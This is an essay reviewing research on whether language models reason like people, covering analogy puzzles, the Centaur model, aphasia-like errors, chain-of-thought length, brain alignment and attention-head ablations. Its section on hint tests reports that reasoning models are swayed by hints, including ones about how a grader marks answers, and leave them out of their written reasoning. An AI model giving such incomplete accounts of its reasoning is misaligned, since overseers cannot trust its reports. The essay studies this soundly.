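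Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the scrambled puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, and that the models counted badly unless they could run a computer program. People have to count too, but they can follow the printed alphabet with their eyes. On this view, the models may have correctly identified that the last letter should move two places but then miscounted.

The explanation is plausible and can be tested. An experimenter could ask a model, without posing an analogy, which letter comes two places after B in the scrambled alphabet. If the model answers correctly but still fails the puzzles, counting is not the obstacle. If it fails at both, the puzzles can't show whether it reasons by analogy. A better test would give the model a reliable way to count and then repeat the puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf note that models counted poorly unless they used a program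 or were given elaborate prompts to write out their steps, so models that routinely use programs and write out their steps may no longer have this handicap. The original failures are therefore weak evidence about whether such models can reason by analogy.

In another case that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, removing the suspected obstacle did change the result. Lakretz and colleagues compared people and models on sentences with clauses inside clauses, such as "The dogs that the girl who the boys know feeds are asleep". A reader has to match "are" with "dogs" across the words in between. People did better than the models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

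How researchers test a model can also change its apparent ability. Hu and Frank compared two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to grammar. One was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to check which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The two methods gave different results, and models often did better on the second. A model could therefore give the grammatical sentence a higher probability but still choose the wrong one when asked.

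These cases don't justify excusing every failure, because almost any task has some extra demand that a defender could blame. The nested sentences make a stronger case than the scrambled alphabet because the failures went away when Lampinen changed the conditions.

### Centaur

To build Centaur, its developers wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language and trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, to predict what each participant did next. The records contain more than ten million choices from experiments on memory, learning, decisions about risk and other subjects. The developers present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

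One of its main tests was the two-step task. In the usual version, a participant chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent. There, the participant chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts slowly, so the best choices keep changing.

The task can distinguish two ways of learning because they lead to different choices. Suppose someone takes the red rocket, lands on the planet the blue rocket usually goes to and finds treasure there. If she repeats the choice that led to treasure, she will take the red rocket again. If she thinks about where the rockets usually go, she will take the blue one, since it is more likely to return her to that planet. People vary in how much they rely on each strategy. When Centaur played the game, its choices showed a similar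 spread of strategies. It also predicted people's choices better than several rival models when a story about magic carpets replaced the rockets.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* compares Centaur with other models on the two-step task by averaging −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made. The last column converts each average into the constant probability that would produce it.

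| Model | Average of −log p | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with retrieved task information | 0.54 | 58% |
| Model designed for the two-step task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, without training on human choices | 0.63 | 53% |
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |

The small gap between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick is the critics' evidence that general-purpose models predict these choices about as well, but the comparison has a serious weakness because the material Maverick retrieved included reward information about the current trial. A participant choosing a rocket doesn't yet know whether the trip will earn a reward, so this may have given the general-purpose models an unfair advantage. When the critics removed the information, Maverick's score worsened to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, close to what a coin toss would score. The critics also had to estimate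 these models' probabilities by asking each one the same question 150 times, whereas Centaur's developers could read them directly from the model.

Their objection to Centaur's predictions of response times is more convincing. People usually take longer to choose when they are more uncertain, and Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in people's times. That uncertainty is calculated entirely from the probabilities Centaur gives to the options. A model that predicts how people's choices vary will tend to predict how uncertain they are, and hence how long they take, even if it makes its predictions by a completely different process from the one people use to choose.

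The critics also score Centaur's mechanisms poorly against a theory of how people do the task. They give it no credit for learning from feedback, because its weights don't change during the game, and none for planning, because it has no explicit table of where the rockets go. These scores rely too heavily on the architecture. Lake and colleagues' networks also keep their weights fixed while they learn a new rule from examples, and the learning happens in the activity that passes through their layers. Centaur might also keep track of the rockets' destinations in its activity. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out, and the critics didn't do that before assigning these scores.

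Richardson and colleagues cite a more damaging finding, that Centaur often still fits people's choices when the task instructions are removed or replaced with misleading ones. A person told to avoid treasure would play quite differently from one told to collect it, so a model that keeps predicting the original choices is probably relying on other patterns. For example, Centaur's training records contain each participant's whole session, and in many tasks a person's next choice is likely to resemble their last few.

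Centaur's breadth is still some evidence in its favour, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, isolated coincidences are a less likely explanation when one model fits many related experiments. But breadth does not rule out an explanation that applies equally to all the experiments, and reliance on past choices could be such an explanation. Centaur may be very useful for forecasting what people will do in an experiment even if it is a poor account of how they decide.

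### Predicting where errors should differ

Most of these studies look for similarities between people and models. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, by Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), also uses a known difference in architecture to predict which similarities should be absent. The task is picture naming, which is much simpler than reasoning, but the method could apply more widely.

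Aphasia is a loss of language ability that often follows a stroke. According to one influential theory, naming a picture takes two stages. The speaker first selects a word by its meaning, then assembles its sounds. Someone with damage to the first stage might call a cat a "dog", while someone with damage to the second might say "mat". LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, also has to select a word, but it writes in chunks of letters and has no stage that assembles sounds. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted that a damaged LLaVA would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients, but not errors of sound.

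The researchers damaged the model by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. They varied the layer, the amount of noise and the proportion of units affected, and collected about 37 million naming attempts. They then compared the results with those of 88 patients on 175 pictures. For each type of response, they measured whether the same pictures tended to produce it in both the patients and the model.

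| Response to a picture | Did they expect a match? | Correlation across pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | Yes | 0.50 |
| Word related in meaning | Yes | 0.32 |
| Word related in meaning and sound | Yes | 0.41 |
| Unrelated word | Yes | 0.44 |
| Invented word that sounds like the name | Unclear | 0.35 |
| No response | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Real word related only in sound | No | 0.11 |
| Invented word unlike the name | No | 0.08 |

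All but the last two of the eight correlations were statistically significant. Rarity doesn't explain the pattern, because words related in meaning still matched even though they were rarer (2.7 per cent of responses) than real words related only in sound (6.3 per cent).

This design makes it harder to explain a match by general difficulty. If patients and the model simply struggled with the same unfamiliar objects, such as stethoscopes, every type of error might match to some extent. Imitation is also a poor explanation, since nobody trained LLaVA on patients' errors, and its similarity to patients in which pictures it named correctly was weak until Yang and colleagues added noise. They used an architectural difference, which usually makes behaviour harder to interpret, to make a prediction that could have failed.

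The prediction was less risky than it sounds, however, because the group's earlier work had already found that a damaged model produced too few errors of the "mat" kind. Yang and colleagues also tested the full pattern in only one model. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.46 for words related in meaning, and from −0.04 to 0.26 for real words related only in sound. Because these intervals overlap, the difference between the two types of error is less certain than it seems when one result is labelled significant and the other is not.

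The most awkward result is the invented words that sound like the right name. Patients and the model produced them on the same pictures, even though the model has no stage for sounds. Yang and colleagues explain that patients have trouble assembling the sounds of a complex word, while the model has trouble selecting the word. If different mechanisms can produce this match, they could also produce the matches that the theory predicted.

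A similar experiment on reasoning could use the difference in working memory. A person who hears that Max is shorter than Leo, then twenty unrelated facts, and then that Owen is shorter than Max may have forgotten the first premise. A model whose attention can reach the whole text should lose much less accuracy. If its accuracy fell as sharply as a person's, its architecture would not explain the failure, and researchers would have a specific error to trace inside the network.

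## Written reasoning and its length as evidence of process

Reasoning models write out steps before they answer, which may make it easier to find out how they solve problems. Given the question about Leo and Zoe, a model may write that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, and then answer yes. The written steps chain the premises, but they are evidence that the model reasoned this way only if it used them to reach its answer.

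### What the text might be doing

A model's chain of thought may be part of its computation, in which case the model gets its answer by reading back what it has written, as a person reads back the partial results of a long sum. The text may instead only accompany a computation that happens in the network's internal activity. Or it may rationalise an answer that the model reached in another way, perhaps by recalling it or by picking up a clue in the question. One chain of thought can do all three. For example, a model might need its written arithmetic and still leave out the clue that made it prefer option C.

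When a problem needs more serial steps than a transformer's layers can perform, the model has to do part of the computation in the text it writes. The height problem has only three premises, so a large model can probably solve it in a single pass, and the written steps may be unnecessary.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering the text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half the steps barely affected a model's performance. The model could therefore do without much of the text, but it may still have relied on the rest, just as a reader can often follow a proof with some lines missing.

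Another way is to look inside the network while it writes. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to detect when a model's internal activity already indicated its final answer. Models sometimes kept writing after that point, and how often depended on the task's difficulty. Stopping them early saved up to 68 per cent of the tokens with little loss of accuracy, so the later text contributed little to the answer in those cases.

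### The cost of thinking

Even if we can't trust the content of a model's written reasoning, we might learn something from its length. Psychologists have long used response times to study mental processes, and researchers can measure the length of a chain of thought in tokens. In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the two measures in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*.

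Researchers gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles with coloured grids. In the grid puzzles, the solver has to work out a hidden transformation from example pairs of grids and apply it to a new case. The researchers measured the models' effort in tokens because processing time depends heavily on the computer, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and the grid puzzles took the most.

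*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the average correlation between human response times and the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 0.57 within a type of problem and 0.97 between types. A correlation of 0.57 means that length accounts for about a third of the variation in response times among problems of the same type. The higher figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it is based on only seven averages.

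The pattern also appears outside puzzles. In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) found that the length of three models' reasoning predicted how long people took to make decisions about online content.

The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports an exception, in which DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. A person would normally need more time for the second task because it includes the first.

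### Different procedures with matching costs

Suppose one solver answers height problems by following the chain, taking one step per premise. Another first fills in a chart showing who is taller in every pair of people, then looks up the pair in the question.

| Premises in the chain | People | Steps for the chain-follower | Entries in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
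| 12 | 13 | 12 | 78 |

The two procedures are quite different, yet the amounts of work they require correlate at 0.99 because longer problems take more work with both. An experimenter could tell the solvers apart by adding premises about people who have nothing to do with Leo or Zoe, which would make the chart larger without making the chain longer.

Hu and Wang summarise letters from critics of the MIT study, who made related objections in the journal that published it. Dujmović compared people and models to a bird and a car, and argued that similar behaviour in two systems does not show that they share an algorithm. Vankov and colleagues found that a setting meant to control a model's reasoning effort had a negligible effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model wrote at length about trivial problems such as 2 + 2, and concluded that the length might reflect habits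 from training.

Yueqing Hu's letter, *"Thinking traces" in large reasoning models: Cognitive cost or performative scaffolding?*, suggested instead that the written tokens might be scaffolding, which influences the tokens that follow without faithfully representing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text's length can track the effort of human thinking even if the text isn't faithful. They defended the match as a similarity in how models and people allocate effort, not as evidence of a shared algorithm. De Varda had already told MIT News that reasoning text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, so the real computation probably happens in a form that isn't language.

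This defence is reasonable, but if it is right, the study shows much less about procedure than it might have. If length measures only how demanding a problem is, the chain-follower and the chart-filler pass the test equally well. Shah and colleagues call the use of length a linking hypothesis, an assumption about which property of a model corresponds to which human measure. A good fit supports a claim about human thinking only if that assumption is right, and length could also reflect instructions or writing conventions.

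Finer comparisons are more informative. Hu and Wang tested two versions of the model GPT-OSS and found that harder arithmetic problems produced longer reasoning than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. People took reliably longer over sums that involved carrying when the problem was written in digits, but not in words, and the length of the larger model's reasoning showed the same pattern. A general habit of writing too much would not explain this, but carrying adds work in more than one method of addition, so the match doesn't show that the model and people used the same method.

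Hu and Wang's main result is weaker. They changed the models' effort setting and found that the match with people stayed the same, which they took as a sign that the match is a stable result of training. But in most cases the setting hardly changed the length of the text, and they had noted that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the length did not change.

Training on human writing could partly explain why the length of a model's reasoning tracks human response times, because textbooks usually give longer solutions to harder problems. In an experiment that Hu and Wang cite, researchers trained smaller models to copy the written reasoning of larger ones, which had learned through rewards for correct answers. The smaller models kept the style, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. This suggests that human writing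 is not the whole explanation. A model may learn more from such rewards than from text alone about how much work each problem needs.

### When people give up

A person who is stuck on a puzzle can keep trying or give up. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalysed data from the MIT study to find out whether models make this choice as people do. Hard puzzles take longer and produce more failures, so successful attempts should be compared with failed attempts at the same puzzle.

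On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 per cent longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle. Models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones, and their ratio of successful to failed length was about half that of people. Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer attempts from models, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30, but those correlations alone don't show that people and models differ in whether their successful or failed attempts are longer.

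Some people who failed apparently stopped early, while others worked hard and still got the answer wrong. They typically made 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

The contrast does not hold equally for every task. When Wang analysed problems about relations separately, successful attempts were longer for both people and models, though each model had made only five to eight errors. The data also include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so the results for models come from comparing different models on the same puzzle. They can't show whether a given model writes more when it fails.

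If the result holds up, people and models differ in when they stop, which is part of how a system reasons. They may still look for solutions in the same way. Two people might use the same method on a jigsaw, even if one gives up after ten minutes and the other carries on all evening.

### Arguments inside a chain of thought

Reasoning text often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and corrections. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied these exchanges and changed a model's internal activity to test whether the exchanges matter. The Decoder describes the work in *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"*.

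The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training, on more than 8,000 problems. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the models' text, and its labels agreed substantially with those of human raters. DeepSeek-R1's text more often contained shifts in perspective and questions that R1 then answered than DeepSeek-V3's did. On one chemistry problem, R1 interrupted its solution with the correction that a molecule was cyclohexadiene, not benzene. V3 continued without any such correction and got the wrong answer.

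These are only correlations, since R1 and V3 differ in many ways. The researchers therefore looked inside a smaller version of R1 and found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) associated with words of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. When they strengthened it, accuracy on a mathematics task rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. The model also checked its intermediate results more often and caught more of its own mistakes.

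This is better evidence than the text alone, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its answers improved. It shows that the conversational style helps produce the answers. But it doesn't show that the model contains several reasoners who debate, or even that debate helped. Strengthening the feature may just have made the model say "wait" and check its sums, which a person working alone can also do.

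A statistical analysis by Kim and colleagues fits this more modest reading. R1's text contained more passages that reconciled conflicting viewpoints than V3's, but such passages had no detectable direct effect on accuracy. Similarly, Richardson and colleagues note that actual debates between several AI agents do not reliably outperform a single model that uses the same amount of computation to produce several answers and pick the most common.

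Training experiments add some support for the value of dialogue. Models rewarded only for accuracy began to write more conversationally without being told to. A small model first trained on examples of reasoning written as dialogues reached about 38 per cent accuracy after 40 further training steps, compared with 28 per cent when the examples were monologues.

Expressions of doubt are still a poor guide to whether a given answer is right. Wang found that failed attempts at the grid puzzles contained more words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of similar length. This is consistent with the experiment that strengthened the conversational feature, because a model may express doubt more often when it is struggling, even if doing so helps it.

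Kim and colleagues report what makes the model more accurate, but they make no claim about whether the text represents a group of people or one mind imagining a group. A person might write the same objections in the same order but think of them through quite different processes.

### Testing written reasoning with hints

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They usually test this by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it.

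Suppose an experimenter asks a model which of Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn has the shortest day, and it correctly answers Jupiter. The experimenter asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is Saturn. The model now chooses Saturn, and writes that Saturn is a light gas giant that spins very fast. The professor's opinion probably changed the answer, but the model doesn't mention it. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the model acknowledges the hint in 18 of those cases, its faithfulness score is 45 per cent. The other 60 answers don't count, because there is no sign that the hint affected them.

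The calculation needs a control, since a model may change its answers even without a hint. If it changes five answers when the experimenter merely repeats the questions, about five of the 40 changes may have had nothing to do with the professor. In those cases, written reasoning that leaves out the professor would be accurate.

In an influential early test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used a subtler cue, arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, but justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

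Reasoning models have the same problem. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave models hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but the models often didn't mention the hints in their reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (2026) measured how much the omissions depend on the model and the hint. A language model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint that had influenced the answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 67 per cent on average across five types of hint, while Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest scorer, acknowledged 40 per cent. The type of hint mattered even more:

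| Type of hint | Average faithfulness across models |
|---|---|
| Pressure to be consistent | 34% |
| Improperly obtained information | 73% |
| Information about how a grader will mark the answer | 74% |

Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96 per cent of the hints about grading but only 24 per cent of those that encouraged it to agree with someone. A model's faithfulness can therefore vary with the kind of hint, so a good score on one kind does not guarantee a good score on another.

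Reasoning models do at least mention such cues more often than other models do, even after allowing for false positives, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). The researchers suggest that rewards based on fixed rules may encourage faithful reasoning, but they lacked the details of the models' training needed to confirm this.

A model that doesn't mention a hint it used has given an incomplete account, but the rest of its text may still have influenced the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes both points in its title. Hint tests are a special case because they offer the model a shortcut. When there is no shortcut and the problem is too long for a single pass, a model needs its written steps much more. Hint tests give good reason not to take a model's explanation at face value, but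 they can't show which steps in a long calculation the model used.

### How well people explain themselves

People also leave out causes of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Position was the unmentioned cause here, as the professor's opinion was in the question about planets.

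In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed people photographs of two faces and asked which was more attractive. Using sleight of hand, they sometimes handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap. Some explained their choice by pointing to details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Those details can't have been the reason for the original choice.

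Psychologists call this confabulation, sincerely giving a false explanation. A language model can also give a false account of its own method, as Claude does when it describes how it adds two numbers. Since the shoppers confabulated too, an unreliable explanation doesn't prove that a system reasons differently from people.

But a shared tendency to give wrong explanations is not evidence of a shared process either. The shoppers might have had no access to the cause of their preference and guessed a plausible one. A model might instead have omitted a hint that influenced its answer because training rewarded answers that look well argued.

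The shoppers also explained their choice after making it, so the explanation couldn't have influenced it. A reasoning model writes before it gives its final answer, and the text can change what comes next. A closer comparison would be with people thinking aloud while they choose between the stockings. If they talked only about fabric and still picked the pair on the right, their words would have left out a cause, as a model's reasoning does. If talking about fabric weakened their preference for the right, their words would also be part of how they chose.

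## Comparing models with brain recordings and reading times

Researchers can compare a model with a person by recording activity inside both while they read the same words or solve the same problems, then measuring how similar the activity is. They call this similarity brain alignment. The method doesn't rely on a model's chain of thought or a person's explanation, neither of which is a reliable record of how an answer came about. The comparison has to be indirect, because a transformer's units don't correspond one-to-one with a person's neurons.

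### How to compare a network with a brain

One method tests whether two systems treat the same things as similar. Suppose a person and a model both read the words "cat", "dog", "hammer" and "saw". In one part of the model, each word produces a vector of two numbers: (1, 0) for cat, (0.8, 0.6) for dog, (0, 1) for hammer and (−0.28, 0.96) for saw. To measure how different two words are, we multiply their vectors entry by entry, add the products and subtract the total from one. This works because all four vectors have length one. The difference between cat and dog is 1 − (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) = 0.20.

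Doing this for every pair produces a dissimilarity matrix. A researcher can make another from recordings of the person's brain. The table shows the model's matrix above the diagonal and an invented brain matrix below it.

| | Cat | Dog | Hammer | Saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Dog | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Hammer | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Saw | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |

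The model's order, from most to least similar, is hammer–saw, cat–dog, dog–hammer, dog–saw, cat–hammer, cat–saw. The brain's order swaps the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth, so four of the six pairs are one place out. The rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89.

This number doesn't show why each system treats the words as similar. The brain might group cats with dogs because both are alive, while the model might group them because both words often appear near "pet". The number also doesn't show whether either system uses this activity, or what each system does next.

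A second method uses some sentences to fit a formula that predicts people's brain activity from a model's activity, then tests the formula on other sentences. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes how Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used this method in 2021 to compare language models with people who were reading or listening. The activity of GPT-2, an early relative of ChatGPT, predicted people's brain activity especially well.

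### What a match can establish

Many researchers have taken such results as a sign that models and brains compute in similar ways. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object that this inference affirms the consequent. If a model does what people do, its activity should correlate with theirs, but a correlation doesn't establish that the model does what people do. They illustrate this with a clockwork clock and a digital one that have identical faces but work differently, a case similar to the shopkeeper's two tills.

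Guest and Martin also point out that researchers assume a good match means a shared mechanism, but don't apply this reasoning consistently. Some networks agree with people about ordinary photographs but label a subtly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon. If agreement on the photographs guaranteed human-like vision, this error should be impossible. Researchers usually respond by proposing changes to the network or its training, and keep that assumption.

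The objection shows that alignment doesn't prove a shared mechanism, but alignment can still be evidence of one if different mechanisms would be unlikely to produce it. Almost any system that has learned about tools and animals will represent hammers as more similar to saws than to cats, so the 0.89 in the example would be weak evidence.

### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a cat and the sentence "a cat is asleep on the sofa" are two views of the same scene, so a network trained on images and one trained on text could come to represent it similarly. Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways.

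Part of that trend came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two problems. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and some common similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions even when the vectors are unrelated. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Comparing two 12-layer models this way gives 144 chances of a lucky match, while comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304.

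To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that each photograph went with the wrong caption, and repeated the whole comparison. They then rescaled the real score s to (s − t)/(1 − t), where t is a threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, and any score below the threshold becomes zero.

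They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with text. The correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. They also used a measure of shared neighbours, which takes the ten items closest to each item in both models and counts how many are the same. About 1 per cent would be the same by chance. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are.

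*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap also tended to rise with ability after the correction. When the lengths of the links had to match as well, the similarity fell and the trend flattened, so the models were more alike in which items they linked than in the distances between them.

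These tests support a limited form of convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a philosophical critique from July 2026, warns that even this convergence could reflect accidental correlations rather than genuine representation, and suggests studying the tasks that representations serve.

Convergence makes it more plausible that a transformer represents some things as a brain does, despite the difference in architecture. Futrell and Mahowald cite it for this reason in their reply to Resnik, as a source of hypotheses about the brain. But if most capable systems end up with similar representations, we should expect a match with the brain whichever procedure a system uses, so the match doesn't show which procedure that is. For example, two solvers could represent Leo, Max, Owen and Zoe in the same way while one chains the premises and the other reads positions off a ruler.

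### Reading times and internal layers

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out the prediction that better models should also match brains better, if brains share the representation on which models are converging. The corresponding prediction for behaviour is that better models should match human behaviour better. Reading times seemed to contradict this, because larger language models predicted them worse than smaller ones did.

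People generally read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict. Researchers measure this difficulty with surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next. They usually take p from the model's final layer, whose vector the model's last step turns into word probabilities. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) applied that step to the vector at every layer, including the earlier ones, in 21 models with between 14 million and 66 billion parameters.

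Kuribayashi and colleagues compared the results with several human measures. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The researchers calculated how much adding surprisal to word length and frequency improved predictions of each measure. Higher numbers mean greater improvement, but they can be compared only within a row.

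| Human measure | First fifth of layers | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, 2007 data | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| N400, UCL data | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |

The last layers fitted self-paced reading times worst. The internal layers of larger models fitted human data at least as well as smaller models did, so the earlier finding came partly from using only the final layer. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers correspond to quick responses and later layers to slower ones. The first two rows fit this suggestion well, since both tasks used the same stories.

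The last row doesn't fit, because the N400 is a slow response and the earliest layers predicted it best. With a refined method of reading out the layers, the last fifth predicted those data best, at 37.1 compared with 11.3 for the first fifth. The apparent match between layers and stages of human reading can therefore depend on how the layers are read out. Larger models also have more layers to choose from, so one is more likely to match by chance. Gröger and colleagues had to correct for this problem, but a chance match in one layer would not explain a trend that runs through the whole network.

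### Equal fits from different models

If models that work differently fit human data equally well, a good fit doesn't show how people make their predictions. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small models of similar size. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the words before it, while RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides.

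The human data were sentence completions, not reading times. Given "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for example, people most often answered "hive", followed by "swarm", "bee" and "nest". The three models correlated with people's answers to similar degrees. The highest correlation was 0.45, at Pythia's final layer. The final layers of Pythia and GPT-2 correlated with each other at 0.92.

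Yet the models seemed to reach these predictions in different ways. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply between the last two layers, while in Pythia they rose gradually from layer to layer. If people's predictions develop in one of these ways, we can't tell which from the correlations.

Some of the contrast may come from the measuring method, which applies the final layer's read-out to earlier layers' vectors, which were not meant for it. GPT-2 and RoBERTa use the same table to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, while Pythia uses two separate tables, and this could affect the results for those layers. The models' different training is a stronger reason to doubt that their surprisal values are interchangeable, because RoBERTa learned to use words that a person reading from left to right would not have seen yet.

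### Removing the brain-like parts

Researchers can't tell from a correlation whether a model uses the activity that resembles a brain's. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* by removing attention heads and measuring what the model could no longer do.

The task was to complete a pattern. For example, people saw seven icons arranged as AAABAAA and had to choose the eighth, which is B. The models received words instead, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". The task used eight patterns, including ABABCDC, which continues with D. Each prompt to a model began with three solved examples.

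The human data came from an earlier experiment with 25 adult recruits and 400 planned trials per person. Participants wore EEG caps, which record electrical activity on the scalp, while a camera tracked their eyes. Pinier and colleagues used the 600 milliseconds of activity after a person's gaze landed on an item. They averaged the signal across participants and 17 electrodes at the front of the head to get one waveform for each of the eight patterns. They then compared all 28 pairs of waveforms to build a dissimilarity matrix.

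They then ranked the attention heads in 17 models, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, in three ways:

- **Brain score** measures how closely a head's own dissimilarity matrix for the eight patterns correlates with the human one.
- **Function-vector score** measures how much a head helps to produce the right answer. The researchers scrambled the pattern in a prompt, then estimated how much the right answer's probability would rise if they patched in the head's average activity from intact prompts. The highest-scoring heads are called function-vector heads.
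- **Concept score** measures how far a head's output depends on the pattern alone, whether the items are English words, German words or symbols, and whether or not the prompt offers a choice of answers. The highest-scoring heads are called concept-vector heads.

Brain scores were almost unrelated to function-vector scores. The average correlation was 0.017, and the highest in any model was 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10 but varied widely. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in the Qwen models with extra training to follow instructions.

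Pinier and colleagues next removed heads in order, starting from the top of each ranking. Removing enough heads of any kind harms a model, so they subtracted the loss caused by removing the same number at random. The table shows the largest average loss for each ranking.

| Heads removed first | Accuracy lost beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
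| Concept-vector heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-aligned heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The first row is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen those heads for their effect on the answer. The comparison with concept-vector heads is fairer, because neither that ranking nor the brain ranking used a head's effect on the answer. Removing the brain-aligned heads also did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, over the first 30 per cent of heads removed.

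### Heads that look where people look

Some of the most brain-like attention heads contributed very little. Among the top 20 in Llama-3.1-70B, nine attended mainly to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, and seven to the repeated symbols. Pinier and colleagues call the first group novelty heads and the second repetition heads, and looked for heads with the same attention profiles in all 17 models.

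The attention of novelty heads correlated with people's gaze in every model (0.37 on average), but removing these heads was usually less harmful than removing heads at random. Removing 800 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads in total, lowered its accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, whereas removing 800 heads at random typically lowered it to below 50 per cent.

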